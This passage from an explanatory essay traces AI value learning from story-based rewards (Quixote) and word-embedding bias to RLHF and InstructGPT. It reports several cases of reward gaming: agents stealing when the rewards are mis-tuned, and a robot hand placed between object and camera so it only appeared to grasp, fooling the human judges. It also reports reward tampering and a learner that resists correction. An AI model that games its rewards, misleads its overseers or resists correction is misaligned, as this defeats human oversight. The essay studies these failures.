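| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
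| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

With the same three values, he could choose either city, depending on how he weighs them. In a machine, some process has to set the weights on happiness and consent, and if it sets the weight on consent too low, the machine will again choose the drip.

Loosemore's critics and supporters mostly disagreed about who had to prove what. One comment under Loosemore's essay said that the scenarios were only illustrations, and that although people can guard against any particular disaster, there will be many and nobody can think of them all in advance. Loosemore answered that every failure his critics described depends on a machine that ignores context, and invited them to find one that could still happen with a machine that uses a great deal of it. In a version of the paper for the IEET in July 2014, he also complained that such speculation had done enormous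 damage to the public's view of AI. Neither side had a working system of either kind to test.

### Would learning what to want make a machine ethical?

Petersen tried to show that a machine with a complicated goal might become ethical while working out what its goal was. He starts with a puzzle about how anything could learn a final goal. Suppose a paperclip-making machine revises its goal. If it had a reason, the old goal must have failed by some further standard, and that standard was its real goal all along. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change our goals unless we already have some other goal.

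Yet people do seem to learn new final goals. Dickens's Scrooge comes to care more for good cheer than for money, and we think he is better for it. Petersen thinks people can do this by starting with a vague goal, like happiness, and making it more specific as they fit it together with their other goals and beliefs. They learn by the standard of coherence, which he thinks is too formal to count as a goal itself.

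Coherence also applies over time, because an agent with coherent plans has to be able to count on its later selves. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character he borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, who adapted her from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her there against her will.

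For software, "later selves" is a loose term, because a program can copy itself, split or merge. Petersen argues that such a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and any descendant that carries on its goals. In the same way, he argues, the machine's designers gave it a goal just as it gives goals to its successors, so it should interpret its vague goal in the light of what they wanted, which was useful paperclips. The designers in turn inherited goals from other people, so the machine would end up looking for the best fit among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

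The backward step, which Petersen says is his own addition, is the weakest. I have a reason to look after my successors if they will carry out my present goals, but that gives me no reason to carry out my predecessors' goals. A woman who knows her parents wanted her to be a dentist can become a sculptor without being incoherent. The contraception analogy works against Petersen in the same way. He also mentions, without rejecting it, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could exist who wants as much suffering as possible.

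Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His argument didn't cover goals so simple that the machine has nothing to learn, such as making a paperclip specified by alloy and shape. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, he called his earlier paper the best comfort he could concoct in response to Bostrom, but "pretty cold" comfort.

### Giving the machine the concept in time

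Bensinger accepts that finding the code that makes an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the whole problem. Loosemore would agree that a machine with that goal was safe, but he expects any sensibly designed mind to come close to having it anyway. So the crux is the practical question of whether the makers can take a concept the machine has learned from language and make it the machine's goal while they are still building it.

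The answer depends partly on whether machines become fluent in human language well before they reach general intelligence. Bostrom and others expected adult fluency to arrive together with general intelligence or just before it, which would leave the makers almost no time between a machine that can't understand "be good" and one they can't correct. If fluency comes years earlier, they can ask a fairly weak machine what it would call good in many strange cases, including molecular smiley faces, and correct it before giving that concept any control over what it does. Most of Bensinger's point about timing would then no longer apply, because his seed AI would already understand a good deal of what we mean when it got its goal.

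The makers would still have to connect the right concept to the machine's goals. A machine that has read a great deal will have one idea of what is good, another of what people call good, and another of what pleases whoever is asking. These lead to the same answer in most conversations, but they differ when a doctor has bad news for a patient, and differ more seriously when the machine has the power to change what people say. Makers who wanted the first idea but checked only ordinary cases might end up with a machine that sought approval instead. Soares's inductive learner illustrates a further danger, that a machine with a slightly wrong goal may resist having it corrected.

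Petersen (2020) compares this to an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at a small metal ball flying past, and it is unclear whether it was after a fly, food, or just a dark moving dot. If the frog also needed to sense warmth before it snapped, "dark moving dot" would no longer explain its behaviour, and each extra sense would leave fewer plausible explanations. Petersen proposes pinning down a machine's goal in the same way, by giving it many simple rewards that only the intended thing would satisfy together. He says evolution got us to reproduce in roughly this way, with separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for the young. It worked on average, but it also left us free to pursue those rewards without reproducing, and Petersen concludes that "we have to do at least as well as eons of natural selection".

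## Which systems learned norms from stories and labelled cases before 2019?

None of the people in these arguments had a working system of the kind they debated. Meanwhile, a few researchers built small programs that learned something about right and wrong, or at least about normal behaviour, from labelled cases or stories.

### Killing and letting die

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published results from a small neural network that he had trained on a few dozen short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, usually with a motive or a consequence. Each description was labelled acceptable or unacceptable, so a killing in self-defence might be labelled acceptable and a killing for money unacceptable. After training, the network gave reasonable labels to similar cases it hadn't seen.

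Guarini was interested in a dispute among moral philosophers. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think we can judge cases well without moral principles, partly because a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how a mind could do this. Guarini's network had no list of principles, so its success gives the particularists some support. But he thought they underestimated principles, because revising verdicts is harder than reaching them.

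Suppose someone accepts letting a patient die to spare him pain but rejects killing him for the same reason. You can point out that the motive and outcome are the same, and ask them to change one verdict or explain the difference. If they answer that killing counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it, they have stated what Guarini calls a contributory standard. His *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* treats short, simple standards like this as attempts to put into words how cases resemble one another.

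The network could not take part in that conversation because it produced verdicts without reasons. Guarini had to analyse its internal states to find out how it grouped the cases. The descriptions also varied in only a few respects, so the network's success is little evidence of how it would judge cases in which something new matters.

### Stories from strangers

Mark Riedl and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) came to study norms through their work on storytelling programs. To tell a believable story about a restaurant, a program needs to represent the fact that people order before they eat, and writing such knowledge by hand is slow. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) mention a simple model of restaurant behaviour that needed 87 rules and a game about a school prom that needed more than 5,000.

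Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were paid to write short accounts of everyday situations. Each sentence had to describe one activity with one verb, and writers had to use names instead of pronouns. A typical account begins with John driving to a restaurant, standing in line and ordering food. Ordinary published text would have been cheaper, but writers leave out steps that every reader knows, so a collection of news articles would not show how to take a date to the cinema.

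The researchers' method then merges the accounts. It groups sentences that describe the same activity, using their grammar, the meanings of their words and their position in the story. Position matters because someone at the cinema may wait in line once for tickets and again for popcorn. Each group becomes an event. The method next works out which events must come before others and which never occur in the same story. The result is a plot graph, a compact map of the ways the situation normally unfolds.

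In *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl named the system Scheherazade and used it to create stories in which the user plays a character. According to *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, its stories about a new topic were about as good as simple stories written by untrained people.

### A trip to the pharmacy

Riedl and Brent Harrison then used plot graphs to decide what an agent should do. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), they hypothesized that an AI able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Their system, Quixote, turns a plot graph into rewards for reinforcement learning.

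In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested story-based learning in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to come home with strong drugs or, failing that, weak ones. It needs money to buy either kind and a prescription for the strong ones. Each medical examination has a 25% chance of failing to produce a prescription. The agent can also steal, which takes fewer steps because it doesn't have to ask anyone first.

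Quixote builds the reward in three steps:

1. It lays out every story that the plot graph allows as a branching tree.
2. It keeps track of where the agent is in the tree. Otherwise an agent that earned points for entering the bank could walk in and out forever.
3. It gives the agent 10 points for each event that moves the story forward, multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. An event in 60% of the stories is therefore worth 6 points. Anything else costs a point.

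After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor after visiting the bank. If that failed too, which should happen about once in sixteen runs, it bought the weak drugs. An agent rewarded only for fetching the strong drugs would tend to steal them, since that is the shortest route.

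A 2016 Georgia Tech press release describes Quixote as training robots "to read stories". In the pharmacy test, though, Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand. The graph generated 213 stories and a tree with 827 nodes (points in a story). They also matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The test therefore shows that a correct plot graph of normal behaviour can be turned into a reward that works, but not that a program can get the graph from people's own writing.

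In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent seemed more humanlike. Viewers chose Quixote's agent in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, chose the other agent in 20, and called the rest ties. Quixote's agent won only 14 of 91 comparisons with an agent that followed what human players had done, and lost 42. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote's agent went to the bank between attempts because that was quicker.

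These ratings are rather noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote's agent and the human-based one behaved identically, but 12 of 33 viewers said one of them was more humanlike. Humanlike behavior also isn't always good behavior, since many humans steal.

### When the agent goes back to stealing

In more revealing experiments, Harrison and colleagues damaged the link between the stories and the agent's actions by removing one event at a time from the tree and retraining the agent. The agent still behaved acceptably unless the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs, in which case it stole.

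The reward has no specific penalty for theft. The agent loses a point for stealing, as it does for any other action that doesn't advance the story, and buying is better only because it earns story points. Without those points, the agent takes the shortest route again.

A similar thing happened when the researchers matched events to actions automatically, by comparing the meanings of their names. "Buy strong drugs" matched purchasing the drugs, but it also matched picking them up without paying. Suppose both actions earn the full 10 points. Purchasing requires a request first, which costs a point, so the agent gets 9 for buying and 10 for stealing, and it steals. If the system gives stealing only 80% of the points because it is a poorer match, the agent gets 8 for stealing and buys the drugs instead. Harrison and colleagues conclude that where an unacceptable shortcut exists, someone has to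 tune the rewards precisely.

This is a small-scale version of Hibbard's problem with the smile recogniser. The agent gets its reward for whatever the matching program classifies as buying, which in this case included theft. But the researchers could see the theft, find the fault and adjust the numbers.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that AI systems should represent norms explicitly. They criticise inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of behaviour. Unlike that method, Quixote doesn't try to reproduce every example, but the criticism applies to both. A program with an explicit rule against stealing would still have the rule after someone deleted "withdraw money" from the story. A program could also cite an explicit rule when a person asked why it had queued, whereas Guarini's network had no such rule to cite.

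### How to rob a bank

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 stories by crowd workers about a bank robbery. Its simulation has a robber called John, a teller called Sally, the police and 97 possible actions. A single policy chooses the actions for all the characters.

Without the stories, the agent found shortcuts. When it earned a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it earned a reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself and left without dealing with anybody. With rewards based on the stories, and with events matched to actions by hand, the robbery followed a sequence that the stories support.

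The researchers then let a program do the matching. It scored the similarity between each event and each action, and they varied how high the score had to be for a match to count:

| Score needed | Stories left | Nodes in the tree | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with matching by hand |
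| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | To show Sally the gun for credit on many different events |

At 0.6, the program found matches for events that no action really corresponds to, such as John seeing Sally. The result still passed the researchers' formal test of consistency with the stories, although they admit that most people would find it unnatural. An agent can therefore satisfy the measure while doing something that none of the storytellers described.

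This experiment also shows that Quixote learns what usually happens in a situation, whether or not anyone approves of it. According to Georgia Tech's press release, the system rewards an agent for acting like the protagonist of a story, so an agent trained on John's story would be rewarded for pulling a gun on a bank teller. The pharmacy agent behaved well because the researchers had chosen a story about someone who pays.

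### Who picks the stories?

Quixote used plain lists of actions in simple sentences, though the press made it sound more literary. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016), for example, mentions George Washington's cherry tree and the tortoise and the hare. Riedl called Quixote "a primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning, best suited to robots that have a limited purpose but need to deal with people.

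The 2016 paper also acknowledges that "extreme circumstances" might still result in "psychotic-appearing behavior", a passage quoted in Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*. This is a serious limit because Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried most about extreme circumstances. Harrison and Riedl also had no general way to set the size of the rewards. They used 10 points in the pharmacy and 2 in the bank because those values worked.

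Riedl eventually wanted to give a machine all of a culture's stories. He told Vice that he was uncomfortable choosing among them, because whoever chooses claims to know better than everyone else what is right. He thought that the machine could find the average behaviour if it had enough stories. He said in Science Friday's *How do you teach a robot right from wrong?* that he didn't worry about villains and anti-heroes, because AI is good at picking out "the most prevalent signals".

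However, people in stories don't behave like people in life on average. Murder is far more common in crime novels than in life, and hardly any fiction describes someone paying for their shopping without incident. Riedl's group had paid people to write dull accounts because published writing leaves out such routine events. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, whom Vice also interviewed, called the choice of stories a political question and saw no way to avoid filtering them. I think leaving everything in is also a choice, because it gives the most weight to whoever wrote the most.

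### Prejudice in the word counts

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported what a program learns from ordinary text that was not selected for its moral content. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program computes the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Quixote's automatic matching used word embeddings.

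Psychologists measure people's associations by timing how quickly they pair words, and Caliskan and her colleagues devised a counterpart for embeddings. In its simplest form:

association(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to unpleasant words

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the pleasant words and 0.2 to the unpleasant ones, it scores 0.3. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, as they do for most people. But names common among white Americans also scored as more pleasant than names common among black Americans, and the embeddings linked men with careers and women with family. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) states that standard machine learning can acquire stereotypes from text that reflects everyday culture.

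*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) discusses this alongside a 2016 result in which "man" was to "computer programmer" roughly as "woman" was to "homemaker". It also mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations there and was soon posting racist messages.

How strong the bias looks depends partly on the words researchers use to measure it. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that such measures are fairly new but accepts that the biases are hard to deny. It quotes the claim by Caliskan and her colleagues that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

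Word embeddings may accurately record that writers mention women and housework together, but accuracy isn't enough for anyone who hopes to get values from raw text. The same method also learns that people like flowers, and the embeddings don't distinguish a taste from a prejudice, or a fact about how things are from a view about how they should be. More text of the same kind would only make the same associations more certain. Someone who wants the tastes without the prejudices needs some other standard, which could be as simple as a person looking at the results and objecting.

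### Reading about people who object

In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Stuart Russell described a machine whose only aim is to realise human values and which starts out unsure what they are, much like Dewey's value learner. It would learn from human behaviour, including everything the human race has ever written, much of which describes people doing things and other people getting upset about it.

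Stuart Russell gave the example of a household robot that finds nothing in the fridge for the hungry children and might cook the cat unless it knows that the cat's sentimental value is greater than its nutritional value. Few people have written this down explicitly, but many have written about grieving for a pet or being furious with someone who harmed one.

This is different from copying the text. Suppose 80 out of 100 stories that mention a queue have someone pushing in, because an orderly queue doesn't make much of a story. A program that copies the most common behaviour will push in. A program that treats the stories as evidence infers what people probably care about, given how the stories turn out. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that people mind queue-jumping, then reads that someone pushed in and the others shouted at him. If such scenes are nine times as common in the writing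 of people who mind as in the writing of people who don't, this one story raises the probability to 90%.

A machine that counted ten newspapers' reprints of the same report as separate evidence would become far too confident, because the reprints add little information. A bigger problem is that people also object to things that are none of their business. Newspapers from the early twentieth century contain plenty of anger at women who wanted to vote, and a machine that took every objection at face value would conclude that women were wrong to want the vote. Russell's machine needs an account of why people object, including when the reason is prejudice or self-interest.

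Russell described a way to design machines but had no trained system that used it. His idea handles Caliskan's result better than Riedl's average would, because a machine that treats a prejudice as evidence about its author need not adopt it. But the machine could still adopt the prejudice if its model of authors is poor.

### Where the motivation came from

None of these programs acquired a goal by understanding a description of it. Guarini's network and the word embeddings had no goals at all. Quixote's agent had one, but engineers linked it to the stories by rewarding steps that moved a story forward. They also set the size of that reward and the penalty for every other step.

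Those decisions could outweigh the stories. Suppose that buying the drugs earns 50 more story points than stealing them but takes 12 more unrewarded steps. With a penalty of 1 point per step, buying scores 38 points higher. If the engineers set the penalty at 5, stealing scores 10 points higher, even though the stories and the agent's information about them are the same. Quixote is a small example of Bensinger's gap between having a description of what people want and acting on it, although its designers could change the numbers at any time.

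Harrison and Riedl's successors kept this structure and improved its parts. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one, to train a program that recognises acceptable behaviour. It combines Quixote's use of stories with Guarini's use of labels, and it addresses the bank robbery problem because the comic marks which boy to imitate. *Story Shaping* (2023) rewards an agent for how it completes a task as well as for completing it. AI companies have since also started training language models on written principles, which state directly what the pharmacy stories only implied.

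## How did learning from human approval become RLHF?

Quixote's rewards came from stories written beforehand. In a separate line of work, a person watched the agent and told it whether it was doing well. The first such systems played simple games, and companies now use a later version of the method to train chatbots.

### Good move, bad move

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, taught an agent to play Tetris by having a person watch the pieces fall and signal approval or disapproval. The agent fit a model that predicted this signal for any move in any position, then made the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, improving about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

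Suppose a piece could land in three places, and the agent predicts approval of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. It chooses the first. Each time the trainer disapproves, the agent lowers its prediction for that kind of move, and after a few times it tries the second place. When the trainer gives no signal, the agent learns nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone told their trainers they would have about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the experiment.

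A reinforcement learner normally tries to maximize its total future reward, but TAMER's agent considers only how much the trainer will approve of its next action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that this is enough because the trainer already considers long-term consequences when judging an action. For example, a good Tetris player objects as soon as a piece covers a hole, even though the hole causes trouble much later.

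This makes the agent only as far-sighted as its trainer. It also removes one reason to cheat. An agent that maximizes approval over its lifetime might spend a week gaining control of the buttons, but an agent that maximizes approval only from the next press would gain nothing from that plan.

### Doing what the overseer would approve of

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed something similar for much more capable machines. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that chooses the action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". In practice it takes the action with the highest expected rating from its overseer, whereas a utility maximiser takes the one with the highest expected utility. In chess, a utility maximiser whose goal is to win plays the move most likely to win. An approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think best, so it can't use a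 brilliant move that the overseer would never appreciate.

The difference is more attractive in Yudkowsky's example of the burning building. The Outcome Pump scored only how far your mother ended up from the fire, so an explosion scored well. An approval-directed agent would predict your opinion of blowing up the building, even if you hadn't thought of explosions in advance. In effect, Christiano's agent tries to predict the entries in Yudkowsky's table of judgments on every possible rescue.

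But predicting your judgment is useful only if you would judge well. You might approve a long computer program without realizing that it would cause an explosion. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to improve along with the agent, with earlier, weaker AI systems helping people assess later ones.

He expected mistakes to be milder than with a badly chosen goal, because an overseer who rates carelessly produces a careless agent, whereas a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. He also acknowledged several ways the design could fail. For example, the agent might find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake, or it might adopt goals internally to predict the ratings.

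Even an honest overseer can give ratings that mislead the agent. Suppose the agent can take a bridge, which it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, or a slower ferry, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the ferry 0.01, so the agent takes the bridge. The overseer should instead rate by what is at stake, say 1 for a quick crossing, 0.995 for the ferry and 0 for drowning. The ferry then has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99.

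### Two clips and a question

Rating every action is impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by training a second network to stand in for the person. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the reward that the second network predicts.
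2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the second network, the reward model, to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip, and the clip's score is the total. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of clips A and B, then:

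P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

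Training reduces a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. If both scores were 1.5, the loss for that choice would be 0.69.

People also sometimes press the wrong button. If A scored 20 and B scored 0, the formula would put the chance of someone choosing B at about one in 485 million, and a single mistaken choice of B would give a loss of 20. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of B then never falls below 5%, and the same mistake gives a loss of about 3.

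The formula estimates how strongly people prefer something from how reliably they choose it, which is a weakness. Two clips get scores far apart if everybody prefers the one without a small stumble, but only one point apart if people split 73 to 27 over which is more dangerous, however much the danger matters.

The system trains several reward models and asks people about the clips on which the models disagree most. This is a crude version of what Soares wanted, a learner that can detect what its examples leave ambiguous. The results were uneven, and on some tasks choosing clips at random worked better. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake, which this method would miss because the models agree.

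### What an hour of answers could teach

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to judge each pair, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good in some games, poor in others |
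| A simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | 1,300 | Mostly learned, but changes of background confused it |

These results are encouraging but limited, because each test on the standard tasks with real human feedback was a single run. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better when trained on human feedback than on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

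The backflip is the best example of why the approach is useful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the resulting robot was much less elegant than the one trained on human feedback. Nearly anyone can recognise a backflip, even though hardly anyone can define one in terms of joint angles. Hibbard and Bostrom had made the same point about happiness.

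Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop early. In Pong, an agent whose reward model had learned only from clips gathered at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on Atari games against a finished, frozen reward model, and the agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. These experiments support Hibbard's 2004 decision to give up his frozen recogniser.

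### The hand in front of the camera

Continued feedback did not prevent every failure. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips approved.

The judges saw a flat picture, the reward model learned to predict their verdicts, and the agent found the easiest way to earn a good one. This did not require any intent to deceive. More comparisons of the same kind would have made the problem worse by further training the reward model to favor the misleading picture. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth.

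This resembles the problem in the smiley-face critique on a small scale, with approval in place of smiles. The reward diverged from its purpose because the judges couldn't see the relevant difference. Yudkowsky's fifteen labels don't illustrate that cause, since anyone can see that a molecular smiley isn't a person. The researchers could also fix the problem easily once they noticed it. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents the chance to spot and correct bad behaviour as an advantage of the method, which is fair when the bad behaviour is visible.

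### Reward modelling as a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the method into a plan for much more capable agents. The plan separates *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns from a user, from *how* to achieve it, which the agent learns through reinforcement learning. It rests on two assumptions.

The first is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Most people learn to read each other's intentions, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Hibbard had argued along similar lines, and Yudkowsky had replied that people agree because they share the same mental machinery. Leike and colleagues accept part of Yudkowsky's reply, saying that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising ways and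 that a lot of labelled data may not be enough. But they suggest that an agent competent at a broad range of real tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, in which case people would only have to point to the right ones.

The second assumption is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one, but reading a whole novel for every judgment would be slow. In the plan's example, simpler agents help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People train those agents first, and then use them to train the agent that writes novels. Repeating this process is called *recursive reward modelling*, and it resembles Christiano's wish for an overseer who improves along with the agent. The plan lists as an open question whether the helpers' mistakes would shrink or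 grow from one stage to the next.

Leike and colleagues divide older worries about cheating into two kinds. In *reward gaming*, the agent finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, as the hand did. A better reward model would solve this in principle, but they call gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They propose continued feedback, warnings about outcomes that haven't happened yet, and training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, like the pinball player who opens the cabinet.

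Leike and colleagues' answer to tampering settles a question that Hibbard left open. An agent can plan by imagining future events and scoring them with its *current* reward model, so it has no reason to corrupt that model. However, Soares's inductive learner planned the same way, so it preferred to disable its own training. Leike and colleagues would have to teach the reward model that resisting correction is bad before the agent could resist effectively.

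They do prove that a suitable reward function exists. It rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. The proof is correct but not much help, because nobody could list all the good histories in the first place. They acknowledge this, and think what matters is the practical question of whether a network could learn such a function from a feasible amount of feedback.

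The plan also differs from Dewey's value learner, although Leike and colleagues credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem. Dewey's agent takes into account its uncertainty about its goal when it acts, whereas an agent trained against a reward model usually receives one number and tries to increase it. Leike and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates so that the agent could defer to a person in unfamiliar cases.

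The plan deliberately covers less than the early proposals. Hibbard wanted a machine that served all of humanity, whereas Leike and colleagues consider one agent and one user, and leave it to others to decide whose preferences should count. They aim for a "minimal viable product", which makes sense if people can improve each system before they build the next. Bensinger and Muehlhauser would have objected that the last system in the series has to be right the first time.

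### From robots to sentences

Dario Amodei of OpenAI told The Register in 2017 that the results were still limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*). Language was an obvious next step because people state most of their values in words.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, an OpenAI network that had learned to predict the next word in text from the web. For each prompt a person chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict the choice. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

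*R* = *r* − *β* × log(new chance of the text / original chance of the text)

Here *r* is the reward model's score and *β* sets how much drifting costs. Without the penalty the model could raise its score by writing nonsense that the reward model happened to like. Ziegler and colleagues also give the ideal result of this training:

new chance of a text ∝ original chance × exp(*r* / *β*)

This has the same form as the rule for Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, with exp(*r* / *β*) in place of the chance of surviving a reset. Ordinary text therefore starts out more likely than bizarre text, as the firefighter was more likely than the explosion, and *β* determines how much extra reward is needed to overcome that difference. For summaries of news articles, Ziegler and colleagues set *β* at 0.1, so one extra point of reward multiplies a summary's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. A bizarre summary that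 was originally a billion times less likely than a normal one would need about 2.1 more points to become equally likely. One point equals one standard deviation of the scores of the original model's texts, so this advantage is large but not absurd. Actual training can stop well short of the ideal.

With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's cheerful or vivid continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, in 98% of cases for news articles. Labellers preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but preferred an article's first three sentences to its summaries 60% of the time.

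Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Some labellers probably also checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues admit that the quality they wanted the model to learn differed from what the labellers were judging. When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with one another only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

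In one of their runs, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model earned points for whatever people disliked. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which kept the text fluent. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The reward model captured people's preferences as well as it would have in a normal run, but the sign error trained the language model to go against them. This resembles Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want but doesn't act on it.

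### InstructGPT

OpenAI then took more care over its labels. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI paid a few contractors a flat rate for its next project on summaries and worked hard to keep the quality of their judgments high.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the requests that customers were sending to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger language model. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and trained InstructGPT in three steps:

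1. Contractors wrote good answers, and supervised learning trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

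Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

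The smaller model can't have known more than the larger one, so the feedback must have changed how it used its knowledge. Bensinger had treated that as the hard part. But InstructGPT did it only for ordinary requests, and the labellers who judged the results were similar to those who trained it. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as much, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values".

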